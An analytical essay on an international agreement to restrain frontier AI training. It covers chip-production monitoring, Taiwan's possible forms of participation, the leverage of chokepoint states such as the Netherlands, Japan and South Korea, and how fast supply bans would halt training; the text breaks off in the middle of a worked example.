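The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring factories. American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they could not enter the factories. An AI chip fits in a pocket and its abilities are invisible from the outside, so chip monitors would need access to the production and testing lines. That would bring outsiders near TSMC's and SK hynix's most valuable trade secrets.

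The division of jobs is less clear for China. SMIC makes AI chips in factories that no chokepoint state oversees, so Beijing would have to admit monitors to its factories as well as its data centres. The initial count would also be incomplete, because smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, according to Scher and colleagues. TSMC's records could show who first bought those chips, but not who has them now.

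Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that technically capable middle powers with ties to both the United States and China could also certify and mediate where the two cannot verify each other's claims. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, so trust in it has to come from audits and certificates. Tran's three examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. But South Korea is an American treaty ally and a founding signatory of Pax Silica, so Beijing might not accept it as a referee. Singapore belongs to both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led AI organisation and would be more credible, although it holds no chokepoint. The need for a referee is therefore a weak argument for including the chip suppliers, and their records are a much better one.

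### Developers first or suppliers first

A combined coalition need not start with all its members. MIRI describes a path in which the developer states go first, though it offers this as a possibility, not as a recommendation. The two presidents would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. Each government would then confidentially tell the other once a year about its most consequential AI systems and where they run, and would announce large training runs in advance. They would negotiate binding limits only after that. Monitoring of chip production would take effect with the full agreement.

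The 2026 talks are still near the start of this path. In mid-November, VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the channel for AI incidents was not yet operational. Communication still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

Suppose Washington and Beijing enforced limits at home but the agreement included no chip suppliers. TSMC and SK hynix could sell developers in third countries the chips that American companies no longer needed. Scher and colleagues guess that the next closest competitor would catch up in a couple of years. Researchers might speed this up by moving to a country outside the agreement. MIRI points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could make a large difference there. Washington and Beijing would also suspect each other of buying unrecorded chips through intermediaries, and would find it hard to check without the suppliers' records.

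The opposite order is easier to begin, because the United States and its partners could introduce a chip registry and common export controls without asking Beijing. But at the halfway stage, nobody would have limited any training. American companies would keep buying chips while Chinese companies could not, and China would see the controls as an embargo presented as a safety measure. It would probably stock up before the rules took effect, as it did with chipmaking machines in 2023, and spend more on its own chip factories. By the time the coalition invited China to accept limits, it would have less to offer and China would have less reason to trust it. If the invitation failed, the coalition would have a policy that contained China but did not restrain the leading American developers.

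A half-finished agreement is therefore worth more if it starts with the developers than if it starts with the suppliers, but starting with the developers is much harder. A mixed order would avoid some of this difficulty. The suppliers could start recording chips now, without refusing any new sales, while the United States and China negotiated. The suppliers would jointly restrict supply only once both countries had accepted limits. MIRI lists chip tracking among the measures that governments could start immediately.

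If the negotiations failed, little would be lost, though the United States could use the register to tighten its existing controls on China. To reduce that worry, the suppliers could give their records to a body that the United States does not run, and let China see the totals.

### What existing bodies cover

No existing organisation has all the members that a coalition of both groups would need. The table shows how many of the four developer states and four chokepoint states belong to each of five bodies. The second body listed began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025.

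| Body | Developer states | Chokepoint states |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | 3 of 4: United States, Britain, France | 1 of 4: Japan |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | 3 of 4: United States, Britain, France | 2 of 4: Japan, South Korea |
| Pax Silica | 2 of 4: United States, Britain | 3 of 4: Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
| US–China dialogue | 2 of 4: United States, China | None |
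| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 1 of 4: China | Probably none |

The score for the international network is based on its ten founding members, including the EU, which gives the Netherlands an indirect place. The EU also belongs to Pax Silica, but France is not on the member list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (June 2026).

The entry for the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organisation is less certain. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* names six of the founders, including Russia and Brazil, and counts 12 Asian countries without naming them. Eight more states joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, and most of the members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign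 Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among the later signatories. None of these accounts mentions a chokepoint state, and it would have been major news if Japan or South Korea had joined.

None of the five includes both China and a confirmed chokepoint state, and none has Taiwan as a full member. The first gap looks easier to close. In 2023 China, the United States, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in England. Taiwan was the only one of the eight missing.

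### Taiwan's place in Pax Silica

Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and only about a dozen governments recognise it as a state. Even the United States, which depends on Taiwan's chips and sells it weapons, has no formal diplomatic relations with it.

Taiwan did not join Pax Silica as a member at its launch in December 2025, although China's absence from the group should have made joining easy. Taiwan attended as a guest, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *矽盛世峰會 美副國務卿* (2026). *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*, by the consultants Heidlage and Kolluru, calls it an observer, the same status Canada and the EU had at the time.

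According to unnamed sources in a note to clients, two of the founding members had asked for Taiwan's role to be limited. The note doesn't identify the two countries or give their reasons. It is also not reliable on every detail, since it says Israel did not sign at the launch, while VOA lists Israel among the signatories. The claim about Taiwan is still plausible, because several founders trade heavily with China and had reason to avoid a dispute over Taiwan. If it is true, Taiwan's own partners sought to limit its role before China had any say in the matter.

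The United States dealt with this problem through a separate document, a joint statement with Taiwan on the Pax Silica Declaration and their economic cooperation, issued on 27 January 2026. TAG24's *US declares Taiwan a "vital partner" as tensions simmer with China* reports that the State Department called Taiwan "a vital partner". The article lists Taiwan among five participants that had not signed the declaration. American officials have hinted that Taiwan may sign later. A deputy minister for digital affairs represented Taiwan at the June summit, when it still had not signed.

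Side documents of this kind let Taiwan cooperate without making other members take a position on its status. But Taiwan has no part in the group's decisions, and Washington could change its mind. Xi and Trump discussed both AI safety and Taiwan when they met in Shenzhen. Global Times reports that Xi urged the United States to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and that Trump said he did not support Taiwanese independence. Trump has also called arms sales to Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip", according to *Taiwan's Fate*, an opinion article in Fair Observer. A Taiwanese government would have good reason to fear that the two leaders might settle its role in an AI agreement without consulting it.

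### How Taiwan takes part elsewhere

Taiwan and China already belong to some of the same organisations. The World Trade Organization includes all eight developer and chokepoint states, but its more than 160 members make it much too large to run an AI agreement.

The WTO's rules let a "separate customs territory" join, even if it is not a state, as long as it has full autonomy over its external trade. Hong Kong is a member on the same basis. Taiwan applied to the WTO's predecessor in January 1990 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. In 1992 the members reached an understanding that China's application would come first. Ministers approved China on 10 November 2001 and Taiwan the next day, and Taiwan became a member in January 2002. It has the same formal rights as other members and can bring trade disputes against them. The arrangement worked because China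 also wanted to join, but it took 12 years.

The members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) are "economies". Taiwan joined in 1991 as Chinese Taipei, at the same time as China and Hong Kong, and accepted limits on whom it could send. No Taiwanese president has attended a leaders' meeting. Fair Observer reports that Stan Shih, a founder of the computer company Acer, represented Taiwan in Shenzhen in November 2026, and that Taiwan's foreign minister complained that China had sent the invitation only by email. APEC shows that Chinese and Taiwanese delegates can sit at the same table during a period of high tension. But its decisions are not binding and it has no inspections, so it is more useful as a precedent for naming and seating Taiwan than as a model for control.

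Fisheries agreements come closer to what an AI coalition needs. Taiwan has one of the largest fishing fleets on the high seas, and a catch limit that did not cover its boats would not protect the fish. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 therefore extends to "fishing entities". An annex to the convention for tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific lets such an entity accept the rules in writing and then take part in the decisions of the convention's commission, as Taiwan does under the name Chinese Taipei. Disputes involving the entity can go to binding arbitration. China is a full member of the same commission.

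Other countries have also enforced fishing rules against Taiwan. In 2005 the Atlantic tuna commission, where Taiwan cooperates without being a full member, sharply cut Taiwan's catch limit for bigeye tuna because Taiwanese boats had broken the rules. An AI agreement could copy the idea by creating a category of "chip-producing entity", defined by what happens in the factories, with no reference to sovereignty.

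Taiwan can also make a parallel undertaking, accepting the same duties as the members without joining, a form that MIRI's draft borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government in Taipei signed that treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as never having signed. Taipei lost the seat in 1971, and Beijing rejects the signature and ratification. Taiwan says it remains bound, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear sites under a December 1971 agreement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. The inspections continued after China joined the agency in 1984.

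American power backed those inspections. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States, Washington pressed Taiwan to shut down a research reactor that it suspected of serving a weapons programme. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it relied on American fuel and protection. The United States would have similar leverage to back AI inspections, since TSMC depends on American design software and customers, but Taiwan's chips give it more bargaining power than its reactors did.

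Finally, other states can place obligations directly on TSMC. In May 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended deliveries that September, without any agreement between governments. This method works quickly, but buyers can evade it. In 2024 researchers found a TSMC-made component inside a Huawei AI processor, apparently ordered through another Chinese company. American law can forbid a sale and punish TSMC afterwards, but an international team would still need the Taiwanese government's consent to enter a factory in Taiwan.

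### Which form could survive with Beijing inside

The parallel undertaking has the best chance, because Beijing has tolerated a similar arrangement for four decades as a member of the IAEA and would not have to sign anything together with Taipei. China would also benefit, since inspectors in TSMC's factories could tell Beijing how many chips were going to American developers. The weakness is that Taiwan would accept controls on its most important industry without having a vote in the coalition.

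The fishing-entity form would give Taiwan a say, and China has accepted it in fisheries bodies, where it needed Taiwan's boats to follow the rules. But chips matter far more to both governments than fishing does, and Beijing might refuse to create a new precedent. A coalition could aim for this form and fall back on the parallel undertaking if Beijing refuses. WTO-style membership would be harder still, because it would give Taiwan the same standing as China. American orders to TSMC are a useful backup, but using them as the main instrument would make an agreement between the United States and China depend on American law.

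Observer status would be the worst choice. Taiwan attended the World Health Organization's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but it needed a new invitation every year. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a president who rejected Beijing's view that the island is part of China. Taiwan's WTO membership continued because it needs no renewal. Whatever form Taiwan's participation in an AI agreement takes, it should therefore be permanent and written into the agreement's text.

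The trade rules in MIRI's draft would also need changes before Taiwan could safely accept even a parallel undertaking. ASML would normally have to stop delivering machines to TSMC if Taiwan counted as a non-member, and Beijing could still veto each delivery if Taiwan counted as a member. The agreement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for trade and approve in advance replacement machines and spare parts for TSMC's existing factories.

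Each party answers for what happens within its borders, and China could argue that this makes it responsible for factories in Taiwan. The drafters could avoid that argument by listing the monitored plants by company and address. They would also have to decide who inspects the plants. Taiwan would almost certainly refuse to let Chinese officials into TSMC's plants, but it might accept Japanese or Dutch inspectors, whose reports China could read. Nuclear inspection already allows such objections, since governments can turn down individual IAEA inspectors.

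The coalition should settle all of this before China joins, because afterwards Beijing could block any arrangement for Taiwan that it disliked. But admitting Taiwan first might keep China from joining. The WTO's members dealt with the same problem by approving both at one conference, China first and Taiwan the next day.

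## Can a chokepoint state use its position against a great power?

Giving the Netherlands or Taiwan its own vote in a coalition adds little if Washington decides how that government votes. Much of the case for the chokepoint rule therefore depends on whether these governments can resist pressure from the United States or China.

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, gave a name to states' use of global networks against their opponents. Many of these networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through or cut an opponent off. One of the article's main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. When SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, much of the pressure to do so came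 from Washington, even though the hub was in Belgium.

For chips, the best evidence comes from the 2022 to 2024 negotiations over ASML's immersion machines, the older type that Chinese factories use to make 7nm chips.

### From an American request to Dutch law

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers then bought immersion machines, which they could still get.

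According to Dylan's reconstruction, the United States restricted exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and asked its allies to do the same. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November that Washington could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". President Joe Biden raised the immersion machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte at the White House in January 2023. Later that month Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, concluded a deal with the Dutch to limit sales, but neither government published it.

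The Dutch licensing rule followed in June 2023 and covered ASML's most precise immersion machines. But in September the government issued licences that let ASML keep shipping them to China until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 immersion machines there in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023.

In October 2023 the United States extended its own export law to less precise ASML machines, such as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if the buyer would use them to make advanced chips. ASML assembles these machines in the Netherlands, and Dutch law still allowed their export. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the policy Washington had chosen and required a licence for the same machines. The American requirement then stopped applying to them, so ASML could again apply to its own government for a licence.

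### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

Two American rules make this possible. The first concerns parts. A foreign product normally falls under US export law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value:

American share = value of controlled American parts ÷ value of the finished product

Most goods can be sold to China without US permission if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 percent of their value. ASML could therefore sell a €60 million machine containing €6 million of such parts, or 10 percent, without US permission. The October 2023 rule cut the limit to zero for the machines it covered, so a single controlled American part was enough to require permission.

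The foreign direct product rule depends on how a product was made, so it can apply even if the product contains no American parts. The Commerce Department requires the seller, wherever it is based, to get an American licence if the product meets two conditions. It must be made directly from American technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology, and it must be going to a country, company or use that the rule names. A rule of this kind stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei in 2020.

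ASML has little chance of escaping both rules. It has a light-source factory in San Diego, a large research site in Connecticut, and a subsidiary in San Jose, HMI, that develops tools for finding defects on wafers. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and the chips inside its machines are designed with American software. Even if ASML ignored an American order, Washington could use an ordinary export control to stop the light sources from leaving California.

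The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment in December 2024. It exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands and Japan, which had controls of their own, but covered ASML machines re-exported from certain other countries. It did not exempt shipments from South Korea or Taiwan. The same package restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that Samsung and SK hynix make in South Korea.

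### What former officials said about Dutch leverage

Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials to find out whether ASML had given the Netherlands any bargaining power. Most of the evidence that it did is about timing. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, at a cost to companies such as Lam Research. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, publicly called this a "down payment" that showed allies the United States had "skin in the game". One former official described the American controls as a bet that the Dutch would quickly come to an agreement in response. The controls also addressed an old Dutch complaint that American etching and deposition tools were helping Chinese factories manage without EUV.

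The Dutch then took five months to publish their rule, and ASML kept selling for another seven. Even the American extension of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that Washington had left it no choice. Interviewees gave some of the credit to the skill of Dutch officials, a small group who knew the technology well, worked closely with ASML and had Rutte's personal attention.

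Other testimony makes these gains look smaller. Washington would not have introduced the October 2022 controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. The two governments had agreed the timetable for the January 2023 deal in advance, so most of the delay was planned. The extra shipments were not part of the plan, and when American officials learned of them, they complained to the Dutch government and ASML. The Dutch withdrew the licences for two models in January 2024.

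Washington did not use the foreign direct product rule against ASML from the start, mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances and preferred to persuade. Some had also worried that allied companies would redesign their products without American parts, which would weaken the rule in the long run. No former American official mentioned a fear that the Dutch would retaliate. One called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to apply. Several thought in hindsight that they should have pushed harder.

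This suggests that the Dutch gained time because they were an ally of an administration that cared about allies. ASML made their cooperation worth seeking, but the administration could have offended them without serious risk. The Dutch could lose their advantage under another president even if nothing in the supply chain changed.

For years the allies kept one concession, the right to service equipment in China's advanced factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do this, while American toolmakers may not. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay hostile to the American controls, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that were still resisting rules on end use and on what their own citizens may do. Dylan's conclusion that ASML yields little leverage by itself is probably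 right, but it did yield permission to keep hundreds of Chinese machines running.

### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan uses this case to derive three conditions that a middle power must meet. It must control something the leading power cannot easily replace. Losing it must harm the leading power more than withholding it harms the middle power. And the middle power must be able to survive retaliation, in the same supply chain or in another field such as finance or defence, for as long as the dispute lasts.

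The Netherlands clearly meets the condition on substitutes. It probably fails the condition on costs, because stopping EUV deliveries would wreck ASML, its most valuable company. It also fails the condition on retaliation, because the United States could cut ASML off from the company's own light sources. One interviewee said that weaponizing ASML would require more risk than the Dutch had ever been prepared to accept.

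The condition on costs is too strict in one respect. Suppose the Netherlands would lose 20 units from a cut-off and the United States 10, and the American demand is worth only 2 to Washington. The United States should drop the demand if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 20 percent, even though the Dutch would lose twice as much. But the Dutch would carry out the threat only if they would lose more than 20 by giving in, and losing some sales to China is a smaller loss than that. A government convinced that frontier training endangered its whole population might accept the loss from a cut-off. The condition is therefore a good guide to trade disputes but a less certain one for a coalition that forms out of fear of superintelligence.

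The study is limited. It covers one negotiation, and Dylan spent only a few weeks on it and does not say how many officials took part. The published version is a blog post that previews a longer paper. Former officials may also exaggerate how easily they could have forced an ally to comply. The Dutch never threatened to withhold anything from the United States, so it is unsurprising that nobody remembers fearing that they would.

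The Dutch case also tested a milder kind of pressure than the plans for suppliers acting alone require. The Dutch were trying to keep selling to China. To restrain American developers, they would have to stop selling to the factories that supply those developers, and most of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. TSMC and SK hynix would suffer first, and the Netherlands would want the Taiwanese and South Korean governments as partners.

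### Japan against South Korea, 2019

Japan's dispute with South Korea is an example of a chokepoint state restricting an ally's supply. In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labour before 1945. Japan considered that a 1965 treaty had settled the matter. In July 2019 it began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride (used for etching), fluorinated polyimide (used in displays) and photoresist for EUV machines. In August it removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners. Japan cited weak South Korean export controls and denied retaliating for the court ruling.

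Japan was in a strong position by the test of substitutes, as Korean companies bought around 90 percent of their photoresist and polyimide from it. But Japan required licences for these exports rather than banning them. It approved a first shipment of photoresist in August 2019, and Samsung and SK hynix never had to stop production for lack of materials.

Japanese hydrogen fluoride was the easiest material for Korean firms to replace, because local companies such as Soulbrain could increase output and improve purity. South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to under $10 million in 2020. For photoresist, Korean chipmakers bought from a Belgian plant that JSR of Japan partly owned, and the American firm DuPont agreed to make EUV resist in South Korea. The chipmakers still relied mainly on Japanese technology, but some of it now came from factories outside Japan.

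South Korea also retaliated. Consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and the government complained to the World Trade Organization. The government also announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, but suspended that decision in November 2019 after Washington objected. Japan lifted the licence requirements in March 2023, when a new South Korean president proposed to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation. The proposal came close to what Japan wanted, but it took almost four years and a change of government in Seoul, so little of this outcome can be attributed to the licence requirements.

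Japan was the larger economy in this dispute and did not depend on South Korea for its defence, but it gained little and permanently lost most of its market for one of the three materials. A chokepoint state threatening the United States would start from a much weaker position. Photoresist, however, remained hard to replace despite years of effort and generous Korean subsidies, which supports its place on the list of chokepoints.

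### The Netherlands against China at Nexperia, 2025

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers use by the billion. It is based in Nijmegen but owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give himself power to block or reverse the company's decisions. He said he feared that its management was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares under an administrator.

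On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The company made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70 percent of its products at a factory in Dongguan, so the ban stopped most of its deliveries. Other companies make similar chips, but carmakers have to test and approve each replacement. Honda cut production in North America within weeks, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to do the same.

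The United States played a part in both the start and the end of the crisis. It put Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025, the day before Karremans acted, it extended such restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Court papers show that American officials told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. After Trump met Xi at the end of October, the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's shipments resume, and the United States suspended the ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures remained in place.

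The Dutch government therefore had legal control of the company for seven weeks but could not make it deliver chips. China controlled a later step in the same supply chain and could hurt European carmakers faster than the Dutch could hurt China. Nexperia's products are not an AI chokepoint, and the order was about control of a company rather than exports, so the case is not evidence of how well an EUV ban would work. But it is strong evidence about retaliation, and it shows that Washington and Beijing can decide between themselves how a small state's dispute is settled.

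### The MATCH Act, 2026

When the Dutch joined Pax Silica, they were fighting an American bill that would turn the pressure of 2023 into law. Members of both parties introduced the bill, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, in April 2026. It would give allies that make chipmaking tools, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, a deadline to match American controls on China. If they missed it, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies' machines.

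As introduced, the bill would have banned sales of immersion machines anywhere in China and placed tighter restrictions on five named Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Its sponsor then offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a revised text, US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which instead has government departments list the machines and factories within 90 days. The committee approved the bill on 22 April. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said China could not make its own chips without these tools and probably would not be able to for years, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

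The revised text combines the two American rules that already apply to ASML. It covers foreign products made with American technology, those with any controlled American content, and those containing a chip presumably designed or made with American tools, as almost any modern machine does. If an ally adopts equivalent controls, Washington may lift its own for that country, but it must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has weakened its controls.

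The bill also shows how the 2022 concession came to work against the allies. The United States restricted its own toolmakers first, so they lost business that foreign competitors kept. The revised text forbids extending the deadline if doing so would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones.

Dutch ministers have responded much as Schreinemacher did. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November, "We will not simply be told what to do," as quoted in Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026). He added that if the bill became law, the Dutch would ask the US administration not to enforce it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Arab News' *Dutch PM to discuss MATCH Act chipmaking export controls with Trump*. Jetten described lithography as one of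 the few technologies for which both the US and China depend on Europe, and said that Europe was working on a joint response. Sjoerdsma said this response might include countermeasures. Neither man threatened to withhold EUV machines in these remarks.

The European Commission supports the Dutch. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič called Europe's existing controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The EU can offer the Dutch more protection than they had in 2023, because it can threaten tariffs or limit American companies' access to public contracts. That would help with the third of Dylan's conditions if Germany and France accepted the risk of a trade war to protect ASML.

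A lot of money is at stake. Tokyo Electron and the American firm Applied Materials get an even larger share of their revenue from China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese toolmakers have raised their share of their home market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter. A ban would probably speed this up, which gives the Dutch an argument that Washington has reason to take seriously. But the argument appeals to American interests, and Washington can reject it without immediate consequences.

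IO+ reports that foreign companies risk heavy penalties under new Chinese decrees if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. In 2023 the Dutch could use an American rule as an excuse in Beijing. That excuse now protects ASML less, because obeying the American rule could itself be an offence in China.

In early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Both chambers still have to vote on the package. Negotiators had softened one part so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so.

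Stan gives the deadline as 150 days, the figure in the original bill, but the revised House text allows 240 days from enactment and one extension of up to 60 days. If the longer period stays in the bill and Trump signs it in late December, the Netherlands and Japan will have until August 2027, or October with the extension. They will probably adopt most of the American controls before then, as the Dutch did in 2024, so that they can keep making their own licensing decisions.

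### Taiwan, Japan and South Korea

The other three chokepoint states differ in how hard they are to replace, but all would struggle to withstand American retaliation. The table applies Dylan's conditions to each state, supposing it withheld its main product from American companies.

| State | Could the US replace the product quickly? | Would the US lose more than the state itself? | Could the state withstand US retaliation? |
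|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | No | Probably not | No |
| Taiwan | No | Doubtful | No |
| Japan | No, for the newest photoresists | Possibly | Probably not |
| South Korea | Partly, from Micron | Doubtful | No |

Taiwan could do the most damage. American AI developers have no other source for most of their processors, and if Taiwan stopped supplying them, much of their planned spending on data centres would be useless. But Taiwan would also destroy its own largest company, TSMC, which gets about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers. Taiwan's position will also weaken as TSMC builds more factories in Arizona.

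Taiwan's reliance on the United States for defence makes a threat to withhold chips even less believable. Taiwanese leaders have long hoped that the chip industry gives Washington a reason to fight for the island even without a treaty, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Withholding chips from American companies would remove that reason.

Taiwan can still refuse some requests. In autumn 2025 it rejected an American proposal that half of the chips the United States needs be made there. But a few months later it promised in a trade deal that its companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States. It has been bolder with weaker countries. In September 2025 it announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. Taiwan dropped the restrictions two days later when South Africa asked for talks.

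Japan comes closest to meeting the condition on costs. Photoresist is a small business compared with the chip factories that cannot run without it, so Japan could cause great damage while giving up few exports. Withholding Tokyo Electron's coating machines would add to the damage. But Japan sells many cars to the United States and relies on American nuclear weapons to deter China and North Korea. In 2025 it agreed to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States in return for lower tariffs, which suggests it will pay a lot to avoid a dispute.

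The United States also partly depends on Japan for defence. About 50,000 American troops are stationed in Japan, and the United States could hardly fight a war over Taiwan without its bases there. That gives Japan some protection against the harshest American threats, but the protection comes from geography, and Japan would have it even if it made no photoresist.

South Korea is in the weakest position. Micron could supply part of the memory that American companies need, and chips are South Korea's largest export. The United States has long kept about 28,500 troops there to deter the North. It also has leverage over the country's two memory makers, because both run large factories in China that use American equipment. In 2025 Washington replaced their standing permission to supply those factories with licences they must renew each year. If Seoul restricted memory sales to American companies,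 Washington could refuse the next renewal.

All of these states have more room to act against China, because the United States would be on their side. Park recounts that Washington persuaded Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, even though some Japanese politicians and companies feared Chinese retaliation. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of foreign entities to which exports require a licence, a step that none of the four had taken publicly a few months earlier. This leverage depends on Washington's continued support, and the settlement over Nexperia shows that Washington may reach its own agreement with Beijing.

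A chokepoint state can also prepare for Chinese retaliation. In 2010 China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat captain. Japan then financed a mine in Australia, built up stocks and learned to use less rare earth material. Over the next decade or so, it reduced China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to 60 percent. Similar preparation for a dispute with the United States would mean replacing American design software, machine parts and military protection, and none of the four governments is trying to replace all of these.

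## How fast and for how long each kind of member can stop frontier training

Even a chokepoint state that could withstand retaliation could not end a training run, because it controls only the supply of new chips and developers keep the ones they already have. A developer state can stop a run the day it gives the order, but only on its own territory or at its own companies.

### Stopping and restarting a run

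The US government needed no new law for its June 2026 directive to Anthropic, and the company obeyed at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that a January 2025 rule put the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 stayed in force. The directive concerned finished models, however, so an order to halt training might need a different legal basis and take longer to prepare.

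Developers could not easily escape such an order by moving abroad. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a company that wanted to move sooner would need a large existing site, and there are few outside the two main developer states. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries.

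An order to stop is also easy to reverse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could abandon their draft agreement and resume training quickly, because it leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using current models. They think a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. A supply ban falls between these two in how quickly it can be reversed, since a developer that had missed two years of chip deliveries would not receive them all as soon as the ban ended.

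### Chips, memory, servicing and machines

Supply measures differ a lot in how soon they affect training. Refusing to sell finished chips works fastest, since the developer goes without the computing power as soon as a shipment fails to arrive. A ban on memory sales is the next fastest. Epoch AI, in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip, so a ban would affect a chip designer with no memory in stock within half a year.

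But buyers usually have a stockpile. Chinese firms acquired about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before American controls began. Epoch expects them to run out in 2026, so the ban would take between one and two years to have its full effect.

A ban on servicing would probably take longer to have an effect than a ban on memory would for a buyer without stocks. A chipmaking machine runs until it needs a part or an adjustment that local engineers cannot provide. How soon that happens depends on how many spare parts the factory has stored and how much its staff have learned. The allies have kept servicing China's machines, so the delay under a full ban has never been measured.

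Refusing to sell new chipmaking machines is the slowest measure to take effect, but its effect lasts longest. AI chips typically last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many, according to the notes to the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Seven years after the Dutch blocked China's first EUV machine, SMIC still makes AI chips, but its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

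### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that leading clusters (groups of linked chips that train one model) grow 2.5-fold a year, and that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. Then all deliveries to one developer stop. Its existing chips keep working, so compared with the trend it has

share of trend computing power after t years = 1 ÷ 2.5^t

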